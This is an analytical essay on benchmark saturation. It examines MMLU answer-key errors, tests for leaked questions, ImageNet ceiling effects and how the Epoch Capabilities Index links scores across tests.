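MMLU scores kept rising after mid-2024, when the best were about 88%. OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, reached 91.8% in December 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). To see how much of such a rise remains after correction, we need scores on both versions of the test. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives both for 20 models. The table shows ten of them, including TypeSafe AI's Jev, which picks an option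 without writing any text.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Jev | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 93.8% |

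Li and colleagues ran the 2026 models themselves, once each, but many of their figures for older models are published scores from other groups that used different prompts. Single runs may still be fairly repeatable on a test this large, since Jev scored 91.8% on MMLU in an independent evaluation, half a point higher than in Li and colleagues' run.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, missed 11% to 12% of the corrected questions. The four best models of 2026 missed 5% to 6%, about half as many. Errors in MMLU's answer key can't explain that improvement, although leaked questions could.

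Comparisons between the recent models are much less reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads on the original questions but comes fourth on MMLU-Redux, while Jev moves from fifth to first. Part of Gemini's lead might come from reproducing errors in the answer key. One way to test this is to assume that a model's MMLU-Redux score equals its accuracy on MMLU's sound questions. The MMLU scores then imply that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matched the key on 26% of the flawed questions, Qwen3.8-Max on 87% and Gemini on 103%, which is impossible.

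The supposition fails partly because the two tests weight the subjects differently. Professional law makes up 11% of MMLU but less than 2% of MMLU-Redux, where every subject has 100 questions. The meaning of "corrected" is also unclear. The original MMLU-Redux data marks flawed questions but keeps MMLU's answer key, so each user has to decide whether to drop those questions, change the key or leave them as they are. Li and colleagues describe the labels as corrected, but a new key can't repair an unclear question, and 157 of the 338 flawed questions in the sample are unclear. If a developer kept every flawed question with its old key, a model that got every sound question right and every flawed one wrong would score 94.1%. Four of the 2026 models score within a point of that, which may be a coincidence. Some developers also use an older version with 3,000 questions from 30 subjects, as *Nemotron-Cascade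 2* (2026) does, so MMLU-Redux scores from different companies may not be comparable.

### Finding bad questions without experts

The audit left 8,342 MMLU questions unchecked, and several groups have tried to find flaws automatically. Gema and colleagues asked language models to judge the questions. Claude 3 Opus found 84% of the flaws when given retrieved web passages, but it also marked many sound questions as flawed.

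Land and Bikel used a method that flags items stronger models miss more often than weaker ones do. They didn't run it on MMLU, but they applied it to JudgeBench, a benchmark whose knowledge section takes its answers from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The method flagged 14 of the 102 items there, and they report that errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key had passed unchanged into later benchmarks.

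Their method needs answers from many models. When they used all 114 models, 98 of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key, compared with 90% for 29 models and 71% for seven. The method can wrongly flag an item when strong models share a mistake. It also sets aside items on which every model gives the same answer, so it misses a wrong key that all the models have learned. The data for such an audit of MMLU already exist. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted item response theory to 1,000 models' answers to all 14,042 questions, though they were studying what the test measures.

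A cheaper approach is to use two models and flag a question when both confidently disagree with the answer key. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for MMLU with a Qwen and a Llama model. GPT-4o judged the flags, so nobody knows how often a human expert would agree. Trained annotators checked the same method on ImageNet and found that about two thirds of the labels it flagged but a rival method did not were real errors.

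In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (August 2026), Song and Park replaced the three wrong options in each question with the names of unrelated cities. The answer marked correct should then be obvious, so a question that models still get wrong may be flawed. On a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, the replacement raised the average accuracy of three small models from 60.2% to 98.6%.

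To check the flags, Song and Park matched their sample with MMLU-Redux and found 373 shared questions, nine of them flawed. Their method flagged two questions, both correctly. Adding a language model's judgement raised the number of flags to 11, of which four were correct. With only nine flawed questions, the 95% interval for the share that their method catches without the language model runs from about 3% to 60%. The shared questions may also be unusual, since about 22 of them would be flawed at MMLU-Redux's overall rate.

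The city test may well miss many wrong keys, because replacing the other options removes the true answer along with the false ones. The keyed answer may then be the only sensible choice left, even when it is wrong. The test also produces false alarms. Song and Park reviewed 30 failures across four benchmarks and blamed 21 on the test itself. In 15 of those 21, the question asked which option was *not* true of something, and a random city fitted as well as the keyed answer.

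### How researchers test for leaked questions

Contamination is harder to measure than errors in the answer key, because most developers don't release their training data. Researchers instead look for copies of the questions on the web, or alter the questions and see how the models' answers change. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used both methods on six models.

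Reddy M and Karmakar first searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as exposed if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and its correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% were exposed. The true share is probably higher, since a web search covers only part of what models train on, but a model hasn't necessarily memorised a question just because it is online. They also estimate that exposure adds four points to accuracy, but they didn't measure this effect and instead multiplied the accuracy by the exposed share and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

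For their next test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. The paraphrased version used different words for the same question. The indirect version also described the important people or things instead of naming them. A model that had memorised the wording should do worse on both.

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
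| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

Some of these scores are hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1 gets about 91% on the full MMLU, so 29% on the original wording suggests a fault in how the researchers prompted the model or read its answers. GPT-4o's 59% is also far below its usual score, and the model improved by nine points when it paraphrased the questions itself. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B have more plausible starting scores and lose 13 to 15 points. With about 100 questions, a drop of that size is roughly two standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

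Rewriting can also make a question harder, because the model has to work out what an indirect description refers to before it can answer. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a study of whether chatbots built for one job refuse unrelated requests, disguised MMLU questions as queries to a bank's assistant. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 71.3% and Gemma's from 81.4% to 67.4%. These drops are about as large as the ones that Reddy M and Karmakar attribute to memory, and a model that had never seen MMLU might well lose points because the rewritten questions are harder. To separate the two causes, researchers could rewrite some new questions in the same way and treat only the extra loss on the old ones as evidence of memory.

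Another kind of test withholds part of the question. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. Five of the six models reproduced the exact text between 13% and 21% of the time. This is better evidence that questions leaked than a drop in accuracy is, because knowing the subject does little to help a model produce the exact words of a wrong answer. Some options are easy to guess, though, such as "III only" when the others include "I only" and "II only".

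They also hid the longest word in each question, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 filled it in correctly at least half the time. Language models are trained to predict missing words, so this shows little about whether they memorized the questions. The headline figure, that 72.5% of questions trigger "memorization signals", combines this test with a loose version of the hidden-option test, so it is much too high as an estimate of contamination. Song and Park hid the whole question instead. Their three small models still got 32.5% on MMLU from the options alone, compared with 25% for guessing. Either the models had seen those options before, or the right answers tend to look different from the wrong ones.

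Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing an equivalent test from fresh material. *MMLU-CF* (2024) introduces such a test and keeps its test questions private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Its makers also wanted it to be challenging, so the 14.6-point gap combines the effects of harder questions and of no longer being able to rely on memorised answers. One model's drop isn't enough to separate the two effects. If the new questions are just harder, models of similar ability should lose similar amounts, but a model that had memorised MMLU should lose more than its peers.

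MMLU-Redux offers another test that doesn't depend on difficulty. Its sample contains 107 questions with a wrong key, and knowledge of the subject should lead a model away from the keyed answers. Matching the key on most of them would suggest that the model had seen the questions and their keyed answers in training. Land and Bikel found this pattern in one reward model on other benchmarks.

### From 88% to 92%

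Errors in the answer key can lower a model's score, and leaked questions can raise it, so two models with different knowledge can score almost the same. Suppose that 6.5% of the questions are flawed. One model knows 95% of the sound questions and matches the key on a fifth of the flawed ones, so it scores 90.1%. Another knows 90% of the sound questions and would also match the key on a fifth of the flawed ones, but it has memorised a random third of the test with the key's answers, which raises its score to 90.3%.

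A rise from 88% to 92% on MMLU's 14,042 questions means about 560 more answers match the key. That is 11 standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. The flawed questions can't explain much of it either. There are about 910 of them, and a model that improved only on these would have to go from matching, say, 25% of their keys to matching 87%. Most of the extra matches must therefore be on sound questions, which fits the rise of five or six points on MMLU-Redux between 2024 and 2026.

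Part of the rise may come from how developers run the test. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4o gained 1.5 points on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning. If an old model was tested without written reasoning and a new one with it, the gap between their scores would reflect the change in method as well as the change in model.

Leaks could contribute too, but a leaked question helps only if the model would otherwise have missed it. A model that scores 88% would have to memorise a third of the questions it misses to gain four points. If it memorised only the 13.8% of questions that Reddy M and Karmakar found online, it would gain about 1.7 points. The older models could have seen the same pages, so only extra memorisation by the newer ones counts towards the rise. So a good part of the four points is probably real improvement at answering exam questions, though nobody can say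 how much without fresh questions of equal difficulty.

The size of that improvement also depends on the assumed ceiling. On the logistic scale with a 25% guessing floor, going from 88% to 92% is a gain of 1.4 units of ability if the ceiling is 93.5%, which counts every flawed question as a lost point. With the more realistic ceilings of 95.2% and 97.3%, the gain is 0.9 and 0.6 units, so using the 93.5% ceiling would roughly double the apparent growth.

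## Whether vision models with equal ImageNet scores differ elsewhere

Corrected labels can show how much of a gain in score is real, but not whether models have improved in ways that didn't raise the score. To look for such improvements, researchers can test vision models with equal ImageNet scores on other image tasks. If ImageNet hides differences between the models, they should score differently on those tasks.

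When two models tie on ImageNet but differ on another test, ImageNet may have been too close to its ceiling to show the difference, or it may be too narrow, since it consists mostly of ordinary photographs and asks for one label each. A narrow test can hide differences at any score. If two models tie at 75%, the ceiling can't explain it, because they had plenty of room to differ. Showing that the ceiling hides growth requires models that tie near the top of ImageNet but differ in how well they name objects in other photographs.

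### Ties at 75% and 85%

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned to match images to text using pictures and captions from the web. It can therefore label ImageNet images zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *ImageNet-Hard* alongside ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, two networks trained on those labels.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP |
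|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions) | 35.4% | 41.3% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 22.9% | 26.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead models) | 0.2% | 9.6% | 71.3% |
| ObjectNet (objects at odd angles and in odd places) | 36.2% | 30.9% | 66.3% |

The gap on ImageNet-A is partly an artefact, because its makers chose pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The other gaps are still very large and probably come from the training data. ResNet-50 was trained on photographs much like those in ImageNet's test set, an advantage that disappears on drawings, while CLIP was trained on all kinds of pictures. Since all three models scored far below ImageNet's ceiling, the gaps clearly reflect a narrow test rather than saturation.

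*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared a more closely matched pair, a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and a vision transformer of about the same size. Both had trained on ImageNet's labels and scored 85.5% there. To see how well each model's features carried over to new tasks, the researchers froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on top of it for each of 19 other datasets. ConvNeXt averaged 71.0% and the transformer 67.8%. The gap was widest, at 50.0% to 45.4%, on a group of tasks that depend on the layout of a scene, such as counting objects.

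The two models also differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and in whether they relied more on an object's shape or its texture. But they did about equally well, on average, on other test sets that use ImageNet's classes. The tie on ImageNet was therefore a fair guide to how well they recognize those classes, but not to how they differ in other ways. With only one pair of models, it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the training caused the differences.

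Vishniakov and colleagues also tested two CLIP-style models, which scored 67.0% and 66.3% on ImageNet. Both averaged 72.2% on the 19 datasets, slightly more than the ConvNeXt that scored over 18 points higher on ImageNet.

### The best of 324 crops

Some differences between models may come from how the pictures are framed. Taesiri and colleagues resized each ImageNet picture to 36 sizes and cut a square from nine places in each, which gave 324 versions. They counted a picture as solved if the model classified at least one version correctly. By this measure, AlexNet, the 2012 winner, rose from 56.2% to 90.0%, and ViT-B/32 rose from 75.8% to 97.2%. When they also accepted Beyer and colleagues' revised labels, ViT-B/32 reached 98.9%.

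These figures are upper bounds, because picking the right crop requires knowing the answer. A model that can't tell two terrier breeds apart may name one breed on some crops of a picture and the other on the rest. It then gets credit whichever breed is correct. Even blind guessing would solve 32.4% of the pictures if each guess named a different class for each crop.

The measure is generous enough to give models credit for matching wrong labels. If ReImageNet's labels are correct, a classifier that names only what is in the picture can match at most 87.9% of the old labels, so at least nine points of ViT-B/32's 97.2% would come from matching wrong ones.

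Taesiri and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the answers, briefly retraining the network on each test picture to make its predictions across 16 random crops more confident and consistent. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%, whereas a perfect choice of crop would add 21 points. They suggest that image classifiers may have improved over the years mainly by learning where to look. Their experiment is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it, since AlexNet needed 324 attempts to match what newer networks do in one.

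Framing also doesn't explain CLIP's lead on drawings. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP gets 58.2% with one crop, while ResNet-50 gets 47.6% even with the best of 324 crops.

The researchers then searched ImageNet and six derived sets for images that CLIP misclassified on every crop. They removed those with doubtful labels, which left the 10,980 images of ImageNet-Hard. The best model they tested, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0% on it, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. Models can therefore still improve a lot on ImageNet-Hard, though the researchers estimate that 14.7% of its labels are still wrong. The benchmark is also unfair to CLIP, which scores 1.9% because the researchers chose images that it fails on.

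### Rankings that held on new pictures

Other studies found that ImageNet scores are a good guide to how models compare elsewhere. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. If years of tuning to the public validation images had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. A straight line fits the results well:

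$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Each point gained on the old images came with 1.11 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The models' ranking hardly changed, except where scores were close. The model ranked first on the old images, with 82.9%, came third on the new ones, and the model ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, so the change in rank means little.

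*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a 2019 evaluation, apparently the transfer study by Kornblith and others, in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other classification tasks. The match was less exact on some small, older datasets, but the correlation remained strong.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could. They chose 1,000 other classes, picked web images by how similar their captions were to the class definitions, and did not have the labels checked. They then trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent designs, with the same tuning budget for each. The best reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements relative to AlexNet were also nearly the same on both.

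Moritz Hardt generalises from such results in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not, so rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He limits this claim to the ImageNet era, because today's models train on different and often undisclosed data, and a worse model may rank higher if its training prepared it better for the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

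Rankings can stay stable even if models within a point of each other on ImageNet differ a good deal elsewhere, because the nine architectures span 28 points. Near a ceiling, the leaders are tied, so there is hardly any order to reproduce. The best model scored 83% in Recht's study and 85% in Salaudeen and Hardt's, so neither study tested what happens at 90%.

Even below the ceiling, a model with a better ImageNet score doesn't always do better on other tasks. In 2023 Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested models with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. On several of them, models with higher ImageNet scores did not do consistently better. For some tasks, varying the training pictures helped when a newer architecture didn't. Earlier transfer studies mostly used web pictures like ImageNet's, which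 may explain why models' ImageNet rankings matched their results better there.

### Accuracy and human perception

More accurate ImageNet models do worse at matching human judgments of image similarity. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, used a dataset in which people saw a small image patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. The researchers checked how often each network's internal measure of similarity agreed with those choices. An untrained network scores 64.3, and disagreement between people limits the best possible score to 73.9.

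ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of ImageNet's pictures correctly and scored 68.5 for agreement with people's judgments of image similarity. EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly but scored only 67.2. These accuracies are low because the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels to match the patches used in the similarity test. Across hundreds of networks, similarity scores rose with accuracy at first and then fell, peaking in networks with accuracies between about 20% and 40%. The decline starts too far below the ceiling for saturation to be the cause.

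Kumar and colleagues tested whether good classifiers lose track of how different two patches look because they ignore distortions that leave the object recognisable. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its similarity score, so the cause remains unclear.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared 43 ImageNet models with recordings from the visual areas of monkeys' brains. It measured whether a model and a brain leaned towards the same category on the same pictures. More accurate models agreed less with the brains, and the correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.70. Models of the same family behave alike, so the 43 are not fully independent evidence. The result also depends on the measure, because earlier work using a different one found that more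 accurate networks predicted brain recordings better, though the trend was less clear among the best networks.

### Near the ceiling: outlining objects

The best recent evidence on models near ImageNet's ceiling comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a model that learns from pictures without labels or captions. Researchers at Meta compared it with other leading models by freezing each one and training only a simple layer on top. One task was segmentation, or assigning every part of a picture to a class such as wall or tree, scored out of 100 by how well the predicted and true regions overlap. Another was estimating how far away each point in a room is.

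| Model | ImageNet | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 38.9 | 0.59 m |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 42.7 | 0.49 m |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 55.9 | 0.31 m |
| Franca | 84.8% | 46.3 | 0.45 m |

The top three models are within a point of each other on ImageNet but 17 points apart on segmentation, where their order is reversed. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned mainly by matching whole pictures to captions, which does little to teach a model where things are. The gap also partly reflects how readily their features could be used for segmentation. A version of PEcore with extra training from a segmentation model scored 49.3.

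The researchers also improved segmentation within a single model. DINOv3 divides a picture into small patches and describes each with a list of numbers. As training went on, the descriptions of unrelated patches grew more alike, and segmentation got worse. So they added a training stage that pushes the similarities between patches back towards those of an earlier version of the model. The best version of this stage raised the segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy went from 88.2% to 88.0%.

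Anyone following only ImageNet would have missed that improvement. But a test with one label per picture could fail to detect it at any score, because a model can label a dog correctly without being able to trace exactly where the dog ends. Franca's results are further evidence that the ceiling isn't responsible, since it scores more than four points lower than PEcore and SigLIP 2 on ImageNet but is better than both at segmentation.

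### Near the ceiling: naming objects

The same three leading models remain nearly tied when they name ImageNet's objects in new photographs. PEcore and SigLIP 2 both score 81.6% on ImageNetV2, and DINOv3 scores 81.4%, so ImageNet seems to have hidden very little difference between them on this task. Their scores differ more on iNaturalist 2021, a large set of plant and animal species, where SigLIP 2 scores 82.7%, PEcore 87.0% and DINOv3 89.8%. Yet they are within 1.3 points of each other at recognising types of places, where all three score around 70% and have plenty of room to differ. The iNaturalist gaps therefore look more like differences in skill at identifying species than in a general ability that ImageNet no longer measures.

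If ImageNet has a ceiling, gains on it should also shrink relative to gains on other photographs as scores rise. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) gives zero-shot scores for several versions of the SigLIP 2 model and for its predecessor, SigLIP. *DINOv3* lists results for a series of Google models of increasing size, all trained on billions of labelled pictures. The table compares the gains in percentage points.

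| Change of model | ImageNet score before | ImageNet gain | ImageNetV2 gain | ObjectNet gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, smallest size, larger to smaller patches | 74.0% | 5.1 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| SigLIP to SigLIP 2, same size | 83.2% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| SigLIP 2, second largest to largest | 83.4% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| ViT-G to ViT-22B | 89.0% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Each point gained on ImageNet came with 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 in the first row, the same ratio that Recht and colleagues found, and with almost four in the last row. The last row's ImageNetV2 gain of 1.9 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ObjectNet gains are larger than ImageNet gains in every row, so a larger gain on ObjectNet isn't by itself a sign of a ceiling, but the ratio between the two gains rises from 1.6 to about nine.

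A ceiling would produce this pattern, and both of the other tests measure the same skill as ImageNet. But the evidence is limited. The last row covers one series of models, whose researchers trained a classifier on ImageNet's labels, whereas the SigLIP scores are zero-shot. Rounding also matters when the ImageNet gain is only half a point.

How much growth ImageNet's ceiling hid depends on how high the ceiling is. From SigLIP to SigLIP 2, errors on ObjectNet fell by 18%, while the ImageNet score rose by 0.9 points. If ImageNet's ceiling is 87.9%, that gain closed 19% of the remaining gap, which is close to the improvement on ObjectNet. If the ceiling is 95.5%, as the most careful relabelling implies, the gain closed only 7% of the gap, and most of the extra improvement on ObjectNet must have some other cause, such as better handling of unusual angles.

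## Whether language models kept improving after MMLU flattened

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that large language models were improving more slowly than before. OpenAI had just promoted a new version of GPT-4 Turbo with a chart that showed only recent models, so Marcus looked up and plotted older MMLU scores. GPT-3 scored far higher than GPT-2, and GPT-4 far higher than GPT-3, but GPT-4 Turbo scored barely higher than GPT-4, which was 13 months older.

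Marcus himself raised the obvious objection that a score of 85% can't rise to 115%. He guessed that MMLU's practical ceiling might be 95% and thought models hadn't reached it yet. His guess was close to one estimate from the MMLU-Redux audit, which puts the ceiling at 95.2%. The best model of 2026 scores 94.4%. The logistic curve also suggests that growth slowed after GPT-4, even after allowing for the ceiling.

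Marcus then looked for a test with more room for improvement and chose Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort words into groups. He estimated that bright people solve 90% or more, and models scored far lower. Scores again rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, but only modestly from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. They stagnated well below the ceiling, so saturation can't explain the slowdown. He added that five to seven models had caught up with GPT-4, but none was clearly ahead.

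Marcus's case was reasonable, and he called the MMLU evidence tentative. Its main weakness is that both charts depend on the same step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, so they are not really two separate observations. A company can also spend a year making its models cheaper instead of better, and a chart of top scores doesn't show that kind of progress. Marcus's essay discusses a study which found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

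By the end of 2024, Marcus was more certain. *CONFIRMED* cites a journalist's report that improvement was slowing with Orion, OpenAI's next large model. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then the company also had o1, and the two models scored very differently on harder tests.

### The same models on harder tests

If models were nearing MMLU's ceiling, those with nearly equal MMLU scores should perform differently on harder questions or tasks. One harder test is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for people outside their field, even with a web search. For software tasks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. The table gives published MMLU and GPQA scores and the METR estimates that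 Epoch AI has collected.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.4% | 35.7% | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 86.7% | 49.3% | 6.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.2% | 53.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 88.3% | 59.4% | 18.7 minutes |

The four models score within two points of each other on MMLU but differ by up to 24 points on GPQA. Both tests have four options per question, so the guessing formula applies to both. By that formula, the share of questions the model could answer without guessing rose from 82% to 84% on MMLU between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 14% to 46% on GPQA. Although GPQA has only 198 questions here, the gap between those two models is nearly five standard errors. The GPQA gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

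The comparison is inexact because different groups ran these tests with different prompts, and the GPT-4o task length comes from a later version of the model than its GPQA score. Epoch AI couldn't find a GPQA result for GPT-4's original release, so the 35.7% is probably from a June 2023 update. These problems are unlikely to account for the 24-point difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-4 Turbo improved on GPT-4, the step that Marcus examined. GPT-4 Turbo scored almost 14 points higher on GPQA, a gain that did not show up in MMLU scores. But the length of the software tasks it could manage barely changed, which agrees with Marcus's reading of the Connections results. GPQA and MMLU may also measure different abilities, since a model could improve at graduate-level science without gaining the exam knowledge that MMLU covers.

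Scores on software tests changed much more over the following year. According to Utility Dive's summary of Stanford's yearly AI survey, the best model at the end of 2023 resolved 4.4% of a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. OpenAI's o3 resolved nearly 72% by early 2025.

Models have been saturating the harder tests too. GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out in November 2023. Anthropic reported 94% for the models it launched in June 2026 and considered the test saturated. At that level the standard error is 1.7 points, so GPQA Diamond can no longer distinguish models that are two or three points apart.

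MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, saturated faster than MMLU. The best model scored 72.6% when the benchmark launched in June 2024, and the top models scored near 90% by late 2025. Humanity's Last Exam is further from saturation. The strongest models scored below 10% when it appeared in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% that November.

Models now also score near the maximum on some tests that once looked almost impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's September 2026 model, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the abstract puzzle test. Fortune (2026) reports that the puzzle test's creators found the model scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools, but 63% with the standard set. That 37-point difference is about six times what solved examples in the prompt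 added to GPT-3's MMLU score.

A new hard test therefore shows growth for a year or two and then saturates like the old one. Comparing GPT-4 with a model from 2026 requires some way to link scores from different tests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a single ability scale from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has one ability, and a logistic curve relates these values to the model's score on the benchmark. Epoch fits all the values together from the scores, instead of setting benchmark difficulty by hand. Harder benchmarks count for more in judging strong models.

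Models that took both an easy test and a hard one make this possible. Suppose an old model scored 50% on the easy test, and a newer model scored 90% on it and 20% on the hard one. The newest model took only the hard test and scored 80%. On logistic curves with a slope of 1 and no guessing, the calculation goes as follows:

- The old model's ability equals the difficulty of the easy test.
- The middle model is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ units above the easy test and $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4$ units below the hard one, so the hard test is 3.6 units harder.
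- The newest model is 1.4 units above the hard test, and therefore 5.0 units above the old model.

The method gives a distance between the old model and the newest one even though they never took the same test. But that distance is sensitive to small score differences near a test's ceiling. If the middle model had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the distance would be 5.7 units, or 15% larger. A different prompt or a few wrong answer keys could easily cause a score difference of that size. Having many overlapping models reduces this problem, and Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for every model it scores.

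The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity comes more from the logistic formula than from evidence about models. As a more practical comparison, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length when the index launched.

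The index distinguishes between models that score nearly the same on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 90.8% and 90.7% on MMLU, but 139.7 and 161.1 on the index, according to Epoch AI's data. That 21-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

But a single score hides differences between kinds of ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, with 164, but higher on software, with 167. The overall ranking depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

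A model's score also changes as new results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list Fable 5.1 at 166 in late October, two points higher than in Lee's comparison. A gap of a point or two between current models therefore means little. The index also can't correct for developers who tune their models to particular benchmarks. Epoch thinks makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers.

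### Two estimates of the trend

Epoch has published two estimates of how fast the best ECI score rises. In both, the pace roughly doubled during 2024, but the rates and dates differ.

| | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| How it divides them | By date, at 8 April 2024 | By type, non-reasoning or reasoning |
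| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Lines must meet | Yes | No |

The earlier estimate, by Epoch AI, fits one bent line to the 17 models that set a record:

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t_0)$$

Here $b$ is the rate before the bend at time $t_0$, and $b + c$ is the rate after it. The researchers tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest errors.

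The later estimate, also by Epoch AI, fits one line to 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer.

Three choices explain most of the difference between the two estimates. The earlier estimate includes models from before GPT-4, when scores were climbing quickly, and this raises its slower rate. It also counts every model after April 2024 towards the faster rate, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other non-reasoning models, which the later estimate keeps on the slower line. Finally, the earlier estimate uses a bent line with no break, so a sudden jump shows up as a steeper slope, while the later estimate uses two separate lines, which allow for a jump. At o1-mini's release, the reasoning line is about 4.7 points above the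 other, which is most of a year's progress at the slower rate.

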